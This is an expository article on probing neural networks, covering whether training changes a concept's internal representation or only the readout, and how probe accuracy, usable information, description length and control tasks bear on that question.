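# Whether training changes how a neural network represents a concept, and what probes can show about it

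## What is a representation of a concept, and what is a readout?

Further training can change a neural network's answers about a concept in two ways. It may alter the network's internal representation of the concept, which is how the concept is laid out in the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Or it may alter the readout, the later part of the computation, which turns those numbers into the answer. Both can happen at once. Researchers usually try to tell these cases apart with probes, small classifiers that they fit to the network's internal numbers. The subject is difficult in large part because a probe is itself a readout, added from outside the network.

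The distinction matters in practice because if a language model stops giving an answer and only its readout has changed, the information behind the old answer is still in the model. Other training or another prompt might bring it out again. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) connects the question to honesty, since a model can represent one thing and answer another.

### Layers, activations and training

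A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and compute a separate activation at every layer for each token position. A mechanism called attention lets the activation at one position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The model produces its answer from the final layer's activation at the last position.

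A transformer layer adds to the list it receives instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the running total after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where *h*₀ encodes the input tokens, the Attn terms carry information between positions, and the MLP terms (from "multi-layer perceptron") transform it at each position separately. This running total is the residual stream, and it is where researchers most often take their readings.

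A list of a few thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, which has directions. One measures how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying each of its numbers by a fixed coefficient and adding up the results. If that sum separates inputs that have a property from inputs that lack it, the property is linearly decodable. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks lay out concepts in this way. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. "Dog" and "words of praise" qualify, and units that people have no name for may qualify too.

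Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and further stages that reward preferred or correct answers. More generally, fine-tuning is any further training of a trained model on narrower data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. The basic experiment in this field runs the same inputs through two checkpoints and compares what happens inside each.

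### The network cut in two

Choose a layer. Call everything up to it *f* and everything after it *g*. For an input *x*,

$$h = f(x), \qquad \text{answer} = g(h).$$

Researchers look for a representation in the activation *h*, and *g* is the readout. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) makes the same distinction and calls the two parts an encoder and a decoder. Laubrock compares them to two lenses in series.

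A probe is a third function, *p*(*h*). A researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, fits *p* to predict the labels, and tests it on new inputs. Usually *p* is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold. The network never runs *p*. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this the "disconnect" of the method, because the researcher fits the probe after the model is trained and without reference to the task the model performs. (Belinkov uses *f* for the whole model and *g* for the probe.) Both *p* and *g* take *h* as input, but they need not have anything else in common.

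Whether training has changed the representation or the readout can depend on where we choose to cut the network, so the question has an answer only once a layer is specified. Suppose training alters only layer 15 of a 30-layer model. If we cut at layer 10, *h* is the same as before and the readout has changed, but if we cut at layer 20, *h* has changed and the readout is the same. A cut at the input makes every change a change of readout, and a cut at the output makes every change a change of representation.

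The position in the prompt also matters. Strictly, answer = *g*(*h*) holds only if *h* includes the layer's activations at all positions, since attention in later layers can draw on any of them. A probe, however, is often applied to just one position. If a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, a probe may give different results on the text than on the question.

### An example with two numbers

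For example, a network that classifies statements as true or false might have an *h* with just two coordinates. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a sentence with "not" in it. The readout computes *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ and outputs "true" when the sum is positive. Its weights are (0, 1) before training and (1, 0) after.

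| Statement | Actually true? | *h* | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 1) | true | true |
| Paris is in Spain | no | (−1, 1) | true | false |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | (1, −1) | false | true |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, −1) | false | false |

Training takes the network from two right answers to four without changing *h*. A probe on the first coordinate would have scored four out of four before training began. A similar gap occurs outside this toy example. Laubrock found base models that answered poorly about negated statements, although probes could recover the truth from their activations almost perfectly.

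In a second history, the readout stays fixed at (1, 0), so it always takes the first coordinate, and training changes *f* instead. Before training, *f* puts the wording of the sentence in the first coordinate (1 for affirmative, −1 for negated) and a constant 0 in the second. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" then both give (1, 0), so no probe of any kind could tell them apart. Training changes *f* until it produces the *h* in the table. The answers change from true, true, false, false to true, false, true, false, as in the first history, so questioning the network cannot show which history took place, and someone has to examine *h* to find out.

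### What it takes for a representation to change

Looking at *h* does not settle the matter by itself, though. Let *A* be any invertible matrix, a linear transformation that one can undo. Replace *f* by *Af*, so that every activation *h* becomes *Ah*, and let the readout begin by undoing the transformation:

$$g(A^{-1}(A f(x))) = g(f(x)).$$

The network still gives the same answer to every input. In the example, let *A* be a quarter turn, which sends (*h*₁, *h*₂) to (−*h*₂, *h*₁). All four activations move, and truth is now encoded in the second coordinate. A frozen probe, fitted before the turn and applied unchanged after it, drops from four correct to two, which is no better than guessing. A refitted probe gets all four correct again. Does this count as a change in the representation?

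Two transformers can give the same output on every input and still have quite different activations. Their components take input from the residual stream through one weight matrix and add output to it through another, so changing these weights can compensate for a rotation of the stream. Barez and colleagues note that no operation in the residual stream singles out particular coordinates, and that a rotation therefore preserves the computation. A rotation inside an MLP block would not preserve it, because a nonlinear function there acts on each coordinate separately. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that individual coordinates of the stream do have special significance in trained models. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common algorithm for updating weights, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. That finding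 is about the networks training tends to produce, and a rotated version of such a network would still compute the same outputs.

The network computes *g*(*Af*(*x*)) whether training changes the representation from *f* to *Af* and keeps the readout *g*, or keeps *f* and makes the readout apply *A* before *g*. Some changes in the network's answers could therefore come from either the representation or the readout, and we can only tell which one a particular training run changed by recording the activations.

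So a claim that the representation changed is incomplete unless it specifies what counts as the same representation. At least four standards are in use, and a representation can change by one but not by another.

The most permissive concerns information: can anything at all recover the concept from *h*? The usual measure is the mutual information between the concept *Z* and the activations,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

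the amount by which seeing *h* reduces one's uncertainty about *Z*. No invertible recoding, linear or otherwise, can alter it. In the second history above this quantity went from nothing to its maximum.

Requiring that information be in a particular format is stricter than requiring that it be present. Suppose *f* puts the wording on the first coordinate and the product of wording and truth on the second. The two true statements are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the two false ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All the information is present, since multiplying the coordinates gives the truth value, but no straight line separates true from false, and the best linear probe classifies only three of the four statements correctly. Training that moved a network from this layout to the one in the table would make truth linearly decodable without adding any information about it. Whether that counts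 as acquiring a representation of truth depends on how much computation one allows the readout to do.

Geometry is the direction the concept lies along. The quarter turn changed only this one of the three. A change of geometry can be harmless to the network and still make any instrument calibrated on the old direction, such as a frozen probe, inaccurate.

Use is different because it depends on both *h* and *g*. In the first history, *h* did not change under any standard, yet truth went from having no influence on the answers to determining them. A probe cannot detect this change because it does not involve *g*. Detecting it requires intervening on *h* and checking whether the answers change.

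### When an internal state counts as a representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what makes an internal state a representation of something, and their answers bear especially on the fourth standard. Harding observes that in machine learning "representation" is often just a synonym for an intermediate activation. In that sense every *h* is a representation, but not of anything in particular. Explanations of behaviour need a stronger sense of the word. Saying that a model went wrong because it treated a noun as a verb is a claim about what the model represented, and that claim ought to be testable. Harding proposes three criteria for representation as building blocks of a theory, not as a strict definition.

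The first is that the activations carry information about the property, as smoke carries information about fire (an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024). Harding treats this as met when some probe can predict the property well on unseen inputs.

The second is use, meaning that the system must draw on that information to perform its task. To test this, researchers reduce the information in *h*, leave everything else in *h* as nearly intact as possible, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing the information about singular and plural brings this to 50–50, the model was using it. If the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", its output may well be worse, but the intervention has damaged something else.

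The third criterion is that the state can be wrong. Harding imagines BERT, an early transformer, fine-tuned to judge grammar, rejecting the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". One hypothesis is that some activation marks "waltzes" as a verb. The test is to shift that activation towards "noun" and change nothing else. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the activation misrepresented the word. This differs from having no representation at all, where *h* contains no information about parts of speech. The criterion distinguishes wrong answers that *g* derives from a mistaken *h* from those it derives from a correct *h*.

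On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state cannot be wrong about what it carries information about. Smoke, for example, carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that on weaker notions of information, a state can carry information and still be wrong. On Harding's notion, which is one of these, the information belongs to the whole pattern of activations over many inputs, so a single activation can mislead even when the pattern is reliable.

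Two other papers drop misrepresentation from the list. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out conditions for calling an internal state a belief, keeps criteria similar to information and use but considers misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the criterion on the ground that representing and misrepresenting do not by themselves explain anything. It also objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory.

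That last objection matters a good deal for comparing checkpoints. In the first history, the first coordinate carried the truth value before training but the readout gave it no weight, so by Harding's criteria *h* did not represent truth for that task. After training it did, even though *h* had not changed. A definition that includes use therefore counts every such change in the readout as a change in representation, and we can no longer ask which of the two changed. Barez and colleagues' definition of a "feature" (a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it) has the same consequence. Such definitions are fine for explaining one model at one time. For asking what training did, it is cleaner to keep "representation" for the layout of the concept in *h* and to treat use as a separate finding.

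### The same question in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have debated a version of this question for decades in studies of perceptual learning, the improvement of the senses with practice. *Asymmetric stimulus representations bias visual perceptual learning* describes two hypotheses: retuning, in which practice changes how sensory neurons respond, and reweighting, in which it changes how much weight each neuron gets in the decision. Law and Gold (2008) trained monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. As the animals improved, responses stayed much the same in MT, a motion-sensitive visual area, but changed in LIP, an area closer to the decision, which favours reweighting. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) argued more generally that sensory coding and readout can rest on different features of neural activity. For example, the precise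 timing of nerve impulses may carry information about a stimulus while the circuits downstream respond only to their rate. The paper's diagrams resemble the two-number example, with one line that best separates the stimuli and another that separates the animal's choices. More recently, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, found that training can also change sensory responses. They recorded from visual area V4 in two macaques learning to spot camouflaged contours. Activity in the first 95 milliseconds after the image appeared did not change with training, but later activity did, and it carried more and more information about the contour. The researchers attributed this to feedback from higher areas. So in a brain, a change downstream can alter the sensory response. Within a single pass through a transformer, later layers cannot affect earlier ones,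 so the cut between *f* and *g* is to that extent cleaner than any in cortex.

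## What does a probe's accuracy measure?

A probe's accuracy is the share of inputs for which it correctly predicts a property from the network's activations. Accuracy is easier to compute than to interpret because it depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data as well as on the activations, and because any information a probe extracts from an activation was already in the input in some form.

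### Fitting a linear probe

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure.

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations separate true statements about cities from false ones. We choose a layer and a position, say layer 14 and the full stop that ends each statement, because by then attention can have brought in every word. We run the model on a few thousand labelled statements, leaving its weights alone, and save each activation *h* with its label *z* (1 for true, 0 for false). We set a fifth of these pairs aside. To the rest we fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates into a probability:

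$$p(z=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

We fit the probe by choosing the weights *w* and the constant *c* that minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ *p*(*z* | *h*) over the examples. A confident wrong prediction adds many bits to the total, a confident right one adds almost none, and a 50–50 guess adds exactly one. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. For a property with more than two values, a matrix replaces *w*, and the probe outputs one probability per value. We then score the probe on the statements we set aside, and repeat the process at other layers.

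The fitting problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a linear probe's result is fairly reproducible. Held-out statements are essential because a linear classifier in *d* dimensions can fit any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points, unless the points are specially aligned. With four thousand coordinates and two thousand statements, perfect accuracy on the training statements is guaranteed and therefore uninformative. Alain and Bengio faced an extreme version of this problem with image networks, whose early layers can have millions of coordinates, so they fitted their probes to a random subset of the coordinates or to averages over the image.

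Their best-known result concerns ResNet-50, an image classifier. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of held-out images wrong. The error fell almost steadily from block to block, reaching 31% at the last one. They also probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, probes on its random layers cut the error from 8% to 2%. So a linear probe can improve from one layer to the next even when the network has learned nothing.

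### Why training cannot add information

It is tempting to read the ResNet result as information about the image's category building up along the network. That cannot be right. The activation *h* is computed from the input *x* and from nothing else, and no computation on *x* can yield more information about a concept *Z* than *x* already contains. This is the data-processing inequality:

$$I(Z;h) \le I(Z;x).$$

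Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, extended the argument by assuming that BERT never gives two different inputs exactly the same activations. The assumption is mild because activations are lists of real numbers, which are extremely unlikely to match exactly (setting aside the rounding that computers do). One can then in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the inequality becomes an equality. The activations of both trained and untrained BERT therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

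In one history of the Paris example from the previous section, training did add information. This was possible only because the original *f* gave "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" identical activations. Real networks practically never give different texts identical activations, except when the texts differ only after the position being read, because attention cannot reach later text.

Pimentel and colleagues also worked out what a probe's score has to do with mutual information. If a probe *q* has cross-entropy *H*_q(*Z* | *h*), then

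$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid h),$$

and the gap between the two sides is the probe's own error, that is, how far its probabilities are on average from the true ones. A better probe therefore always gives a better estimate, however complicated it is. Their own probes were deep networks, and for each estimate they trained 50 and kept the best. For English parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits per word, and the probe on BERT left 0.23 of those bits unexplained.

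A perfect probe would get the same score on every network that keeps its inputs distinct, so its score would depend only on the language and the labels. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and concluded that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, but they did not offer a way to measure that.

### Usable information

Alain and Bengio had made the same point with a picture of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture helps someone who has to run. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a definition. They fix a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors, for instance all logistic regressions, and ask how well the best member of the family can do:

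$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h) = \inf_{p \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(z \mid h)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h)$$

The symbol ∅ means that the predictor does not see the activation and can only use how common each label is. Usable information is thus the number of bits by which seeing *h* lowers the loss of a predictor in 𝒱. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

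Measuring in bits also corrects for lopsided labels. If 90% of the statements are true, a probe that always answers "true" is 90% accurate, but it extracts none of the labels' 0.47 bits of entropy.

Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext and the plain text have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about, but a reader with ordinary language skills gets almost no usable information from the ciphertext and a good deal from the plain text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, and a neural network's layers can do the same for a linear probe. Training can change how much usable information the layers create.

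### The XOR example

The smallest case uses two independent bits, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The concept is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The activation is *h* = (*a*, *b*).

Given only *a* or only *b*, the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So if a logistic regression starts from zero weights, no small change to either weight lowers the cross-entropy, and because the problem is convex, zero weights are the best solution. The fitted regression therefore outputs one half for every input. Its cross-entropy is one bit per example, the full entropy of the label, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits.

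(Accuracy is slightly misleading here. As with the wording-and-truth layout in the previous section, a linear rule can get three of the four cases right, for instance "answer 1 if *a* + *b* exceeds one half". But a logistic regression built on that rule would be most confident about the input (1, 1), which is the one it gets wrong, and the cost of that mistake outweighs its successes.)

A small nonlinear probe does much better. It can use a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it equals the product *ab*. Subtracting twice this product from *a* + *b* gives the XOR, so the usable information is 1 bit for a family that contains such probes.

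Now suppose the network computes the product itself and adds it as a third coordinate.

| *a* | *b* | *ab* | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree, and *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is linear in the three coordinates, so a linear probe can now decode the XOR perfectly. The linearly usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1, but the mutual information was 1 bit all along because *ab* is a function of *a* and *b*. The only change is that the network now carries out a step that the probe had to carry out before.

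### Description length

Usable information is defined by the best probe in the family, however hard that probe is to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also measure that difficulty. They imagine two people who both have the activations, only one of whom has the labels, and ask how many bits that person must send for the other to reconstruct the labels. Without a probe, sending *n* labels from *K* equally likely classes takes *n* log₂ *K* bits. A probe shortens the message, but the receiver does not have the probe, so the total must account for it in some way.

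Their online code does this without ever sending the probe. The sender transmits a first block of *t*₁ labels at full price. Both people then fit the same probe to that block, and she uses its predictions to encode the next block. They refit on everything sent so far, and so on to the end:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{k-1}(z_j \mid h_j)}$$

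Here *B*_k is the *k*th of the *S* blocks, and *p*_{k−1} is the probe fitted to all the blocks before it. The code is short if a probe can learn the property from few examples. In the XOR example, a linear probe on (*a*, *b*) learns nothing about the labels, so encoding a thousand of them takes at least a thousand bits. A linear probe on (*a*, *b*, *ab*) learns to predict the labels early, and the rest take almost no bits to encode.

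The alternative, a variational code, charges for the probe directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(z_i \mid h_i)$$

The two people agree beforehand on a distribution α over possible probe weights, and β is the distribution after fitting. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, is the number of bits needed to specify the probe, and the second is the number needed to specify the labels given the probe. A probe that needs many finely tuned weights takes many bits to specify.

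Voita and Titov tested both codes on the language model ELMo. When they compared two layers on parts of speech, the layer with the higher accuracy depended on the random seed. With one seed the layers scored 97.48% and 97.31%, and with another 97.38% and 97.48%. The layers' variational codes were 85 and 103 kilobits long, and that order held across seeds. In another comparison, they replaced everything above the word embeddings with random weights. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The probe could still recover most of the information about parts of speech, but it needed more examples to do so. Description length is not an absolute measure, since it depends on the size of the dataset and on the starting probe, but it distinguishes between activations that all give accuracies near 100%.

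Both measures remain in use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds on Xu and colleagues' definition, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description-length probes.

### How strong should a probe be?

Usable information has no value until someone picks the family 𝒱, and researchers disagree about which to pick.

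Those who prefer simple probes worry that a complex probe may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the network. Given the activation (*a*, *b*), a nonlinear probe can report the XOR with perfect accuracy even if the network never computes it. Belinkov cites an early warning, from 2018, that a complex classifier may infer "features that are not actually used by the network". A linear probe can compute less on its own. It also tests whether the next layer could pick up the property in a single step, because each transformer layer begins by applying linear maps to the residual stream. Simple probes also need less data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information has a bound that grows with the complexity of the family of predictors. For linear predictors, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

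Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe that has learned the task and an activation that encodes the answer, because the probe can only use what is in the activation. They argue that restricting the probe only worsens the estimate of what the activation encodes. They also doubt that anyone knows what "simple" means. A network with a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough, so counting layers does not measure ease of extraction. Moreover, the network's own readout is nonlinear. If we cut a 30-layer model at layer 10, the readout consists of twenty nonlinear layers, which could easily compute an XOR from *a* and *b*, so a linear probe's failure at layer 10 does not show that the model lacks the concept or cannot use it.

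Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments, however, exposed a practical weakness in the strong-probe position. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations cannot contain less information than these vectors. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. The deep probes had not extracted all the information in BERT's activations with the data available. So a strong probe also measures how easily information can be extracted, but with a looser and less explicit limit on effort.

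The argument from the next layer's needs is also weaker than it looks. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes properties that a plane can separate from properties that a weighted sum reproduces to within a small error ε on every input. A probe can score 100% on a property of the first kind even if the margin is tiny. Hänni and colleagues prove that the AND of two such properties can remain linearly inseparable after any single MLP layer, whereas the next layer can easily combine two properties of the second kind. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two kinds, so the margin is worth checking too.

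The two camps are in effect asking different questions. A strong probe can test whether a concept is still present in any form, for example after training meant to remove it, while a simple probe is better for studying the concept's format. Belinkov describes a later proposal by Pimentel and others to report accuracy against complexity for a whole range of probes, which would serve both purposes. The question of what training changed is mostly about format, because presence in the strict sense hardly varies between checkpoints. There is also some evidence that format matters for behaviour. Belinkov cites a 2021 study in which a model's predictions tended to follow properties with short description lengths. Any comparison has to use the same family of probes for both checkpoints. Belinkov notes that different probes mostly rank two representations the same way, but the order can flip when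 the measure changes.

### Language models and arbitrary XORs

A linear probe can read a property almost perfectly even when the network has no apparent use for it. In 2024 the researcher Sam Marks expected such accuracy to mean that the network had at least computed the property. Marks ran an experiment to refute a colleague's suggestion that language models often make the XOR of two features linearly readable for no evident reason. The experiment used statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", some with the word "not" and some without. Marks put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. The XOR of these two features is 1 when a statement has "Alice" or "not" but not both, and a model has no obvious use for it. Linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B still read it with near-perfect accuracy. The same held for every other pair of features Marks tried.

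The finding makes it puzzling that probes often keep working when a feature that was constant in their training data takes a new value. Suppose we fit a probe for *a* on data in which *b* is always 0. On those data *a* and *a* XOR *b* are identical, so if both are linearly readable, the training labels fit both equally well. When *b* is 1 they are opposites, so we would expect the probe to fail. Yet Marks's probe for truth, fitted on the "Alice" statements, worked on the "Bob" statements. Transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was weaker.

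Hänni and colleagues offered an explanation for the XORs by proving that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its inputs linearly readable, provided that only a few inputs are active at once. The readout for the AND of *a* and *b* adds the activations of neurons to which both inputs contribute with the same sign and subtracts those of neurons to which they contribute with opposite signs. The two groups respond equally on average and cancel when only one input is active, but the same-sign neurons respond more strongly when both are. The XOR is then *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, where *ab* is the AND. A network can therefore have readable XORs without learning any, and Hänni and colleagues conclude that successful probing may be weak evidence that a model uses a concept.

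Randomness can't fully explain Marks's result, however. Marks also shuffled LLaMA's weights and repeated the test. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their XOR did no better than the 75% that a linear rule can reach from those two features alone. The theorem holds for wide layers and sparse inputs, and the shuffled model may not have met those conditions. Marks leaned towards a different explanation, in which the trained model computes many useful features that correlate weakly with the XOR, and the probe combines them to predict it. Neither explanation requires the XOR itself to be useful to the model.

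*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) offers a plausible explanation, based on a toy model, for why probes generalise anyway. Newgas trained a one-layer network to compute the ANDs of all pairs of 100 inputs, of which three were active at a time. Every neuron ended up contributing to every output, and different readout weights could recover any other logical function of a pair from the same neurons. Newgas reports that the weights for an XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for a single input. Since the usual way of fitting a probe penalises large weights, a probe that could fit the data with either *a* or *a* XOR *b* will tend towards *a*. Newgas notes that this preference can reverse if the penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Marks's data are consistent with this explanation, since "Alice" and "not" accounted for much of the variation among the activations,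 while their XOR appeared only in directions that accounted for much less.

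## How can one tell whether the network or the probe learned the concept?

A probe may be highly accurate because the network represents the concept in a form that a simple classifier can detect. But the probe may also have memorised individual words, relied on a phrase that happens to accompany one label, or learned to compute the concept from whatever information the activations contain. To separate these explanations, researchers repeat the experiment with one thing changed, such as the labels, the network's weights, the probe's input, the test items or the prompts, and measure how much of the accuracy remains.

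### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, changed the labels. They were probing ELMo for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For every word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random, in roughly the proportions in which the real tags occur, and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. "Run" might be an adjective in every sentence. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising the tag that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

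$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. A probe that can memorise arbitrary tags this well could have memorised the real ones too, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, and so did fitting the probe on fewer sentences, presumably because a rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list. Dropout, which switches off random units during fitting, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably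 help.

There is no principled way to decide how much selectivity is enough. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) accepted a nonlinear probe on the language model RoBERTa because its selectivity of 33 points (96% minus 63%) was in line with earlier work. A selectivity of zero has no fixed meaning either, because the real and control tasks can differ in difficulty. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on, one scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7 points.

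A more serious objection is to the argument's assumption that the control score depends only on the probe's capacity to memorise random labels, and not on the network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this on GPT-2, an early language model, by running the control task again after resetting the model's weights to random values. With the same kinds of probe, control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a nonlinear probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear one. Evidently the trained model's activations make words easier to recognise, which makes memorising easier.

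Selectivity can therefore rise because words have become harder to recognise, even if the concept is no easier to read. This may have happened in ELMo. From its first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 points because the control score fell by six points. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better. The same could happen between two checkpoints, so both scores are worth reporting, not just the difference.

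*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports both real and control probe scores for checkpoints of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The control scores changed far less during training than the real ones, so for several tasks the selectivity curve was nearly the real curve shifted up or down. For two tasks about sentence structure, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint but rose steadily. For tasks about short word sequences, selectivity was higher than the real probe's score because the control probe could not predict words it had never seen.

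Many studies now simply shuffle the labels. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which probes language models layer by layer for psycholinguistic properties of words, uses selectivity against shuffled labels as its main measure. But shuffling tests for memorisation only if items from the training set reappear in the test set with the same shuffled label. When every test item is new, a probe fitted on shuffled labels should score at about chance however large it is, so the check detects little besides mistakes in the procedure.

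### Random weights

An older control keeps the labels and replaces the network with an untrained copy. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained LSTMs, a type of network that reads text word by word, with one whose weights were random. They fitted nonlinear probes using a dataset of about 50,000 sentences with labelled words. When they used all of the training portion, the untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech, and within 8 points on 1,327 much finer grammatical categories. When they used 1% of the sentences, it did worse than every trained network and worse than simply giving each word its most frequent tag.

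Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes with plenty of data were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. To test this, they fitted probes to identify the neighbouring words, and these probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. An untrained network evidently preserves information about neighbouring words, and a large probe with enough examples can learn to tag words from it. The trained networks represented grammar in a way that a probe could learn from few examples. A single comparison at full data would have hidden most of this difference, which is a good reason to run the control with training sets of several sizes.

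*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) probed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, for 164 Python constructs. For each construct, the probe had to distinguish prompts that use it (a real `for` loop, say) from prompts in which the same token appears in another role, such as inside a comment or a string. The median accuracy was 0.653 on the untrained model and 0.998 at the first saved checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens of training. Architecture and token identity alone cannot account for that jump, so training must have made the distinction readable. The baseline does depend on which part of the model is probed. For a smaller set of constructs, probes on the hidden units of the untrained model's MLPs already reached 0.802.

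After that first checkpoint, probe accuracy had almost no room to improve. Median probe accuracy was 0.999 after 84 billion tokens and still 0.999 at the end of pretraining, after 2 trillion. About nine in ten constructs scored 0.99 or above. But the model kept changing. Wilam also measured each neuron's average response to a construct, and these response patterns typically differed about three to four times as much between neighbouring checkpoints as between two freshly drawn sets of prompts at the same checkpoint. So a flat accuracy curve near 100% is no evidence that a representation has stayed the same.

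Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give a formula that shows how early this saturation sets in. It uses the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). If the activations of the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the best linear probe has

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

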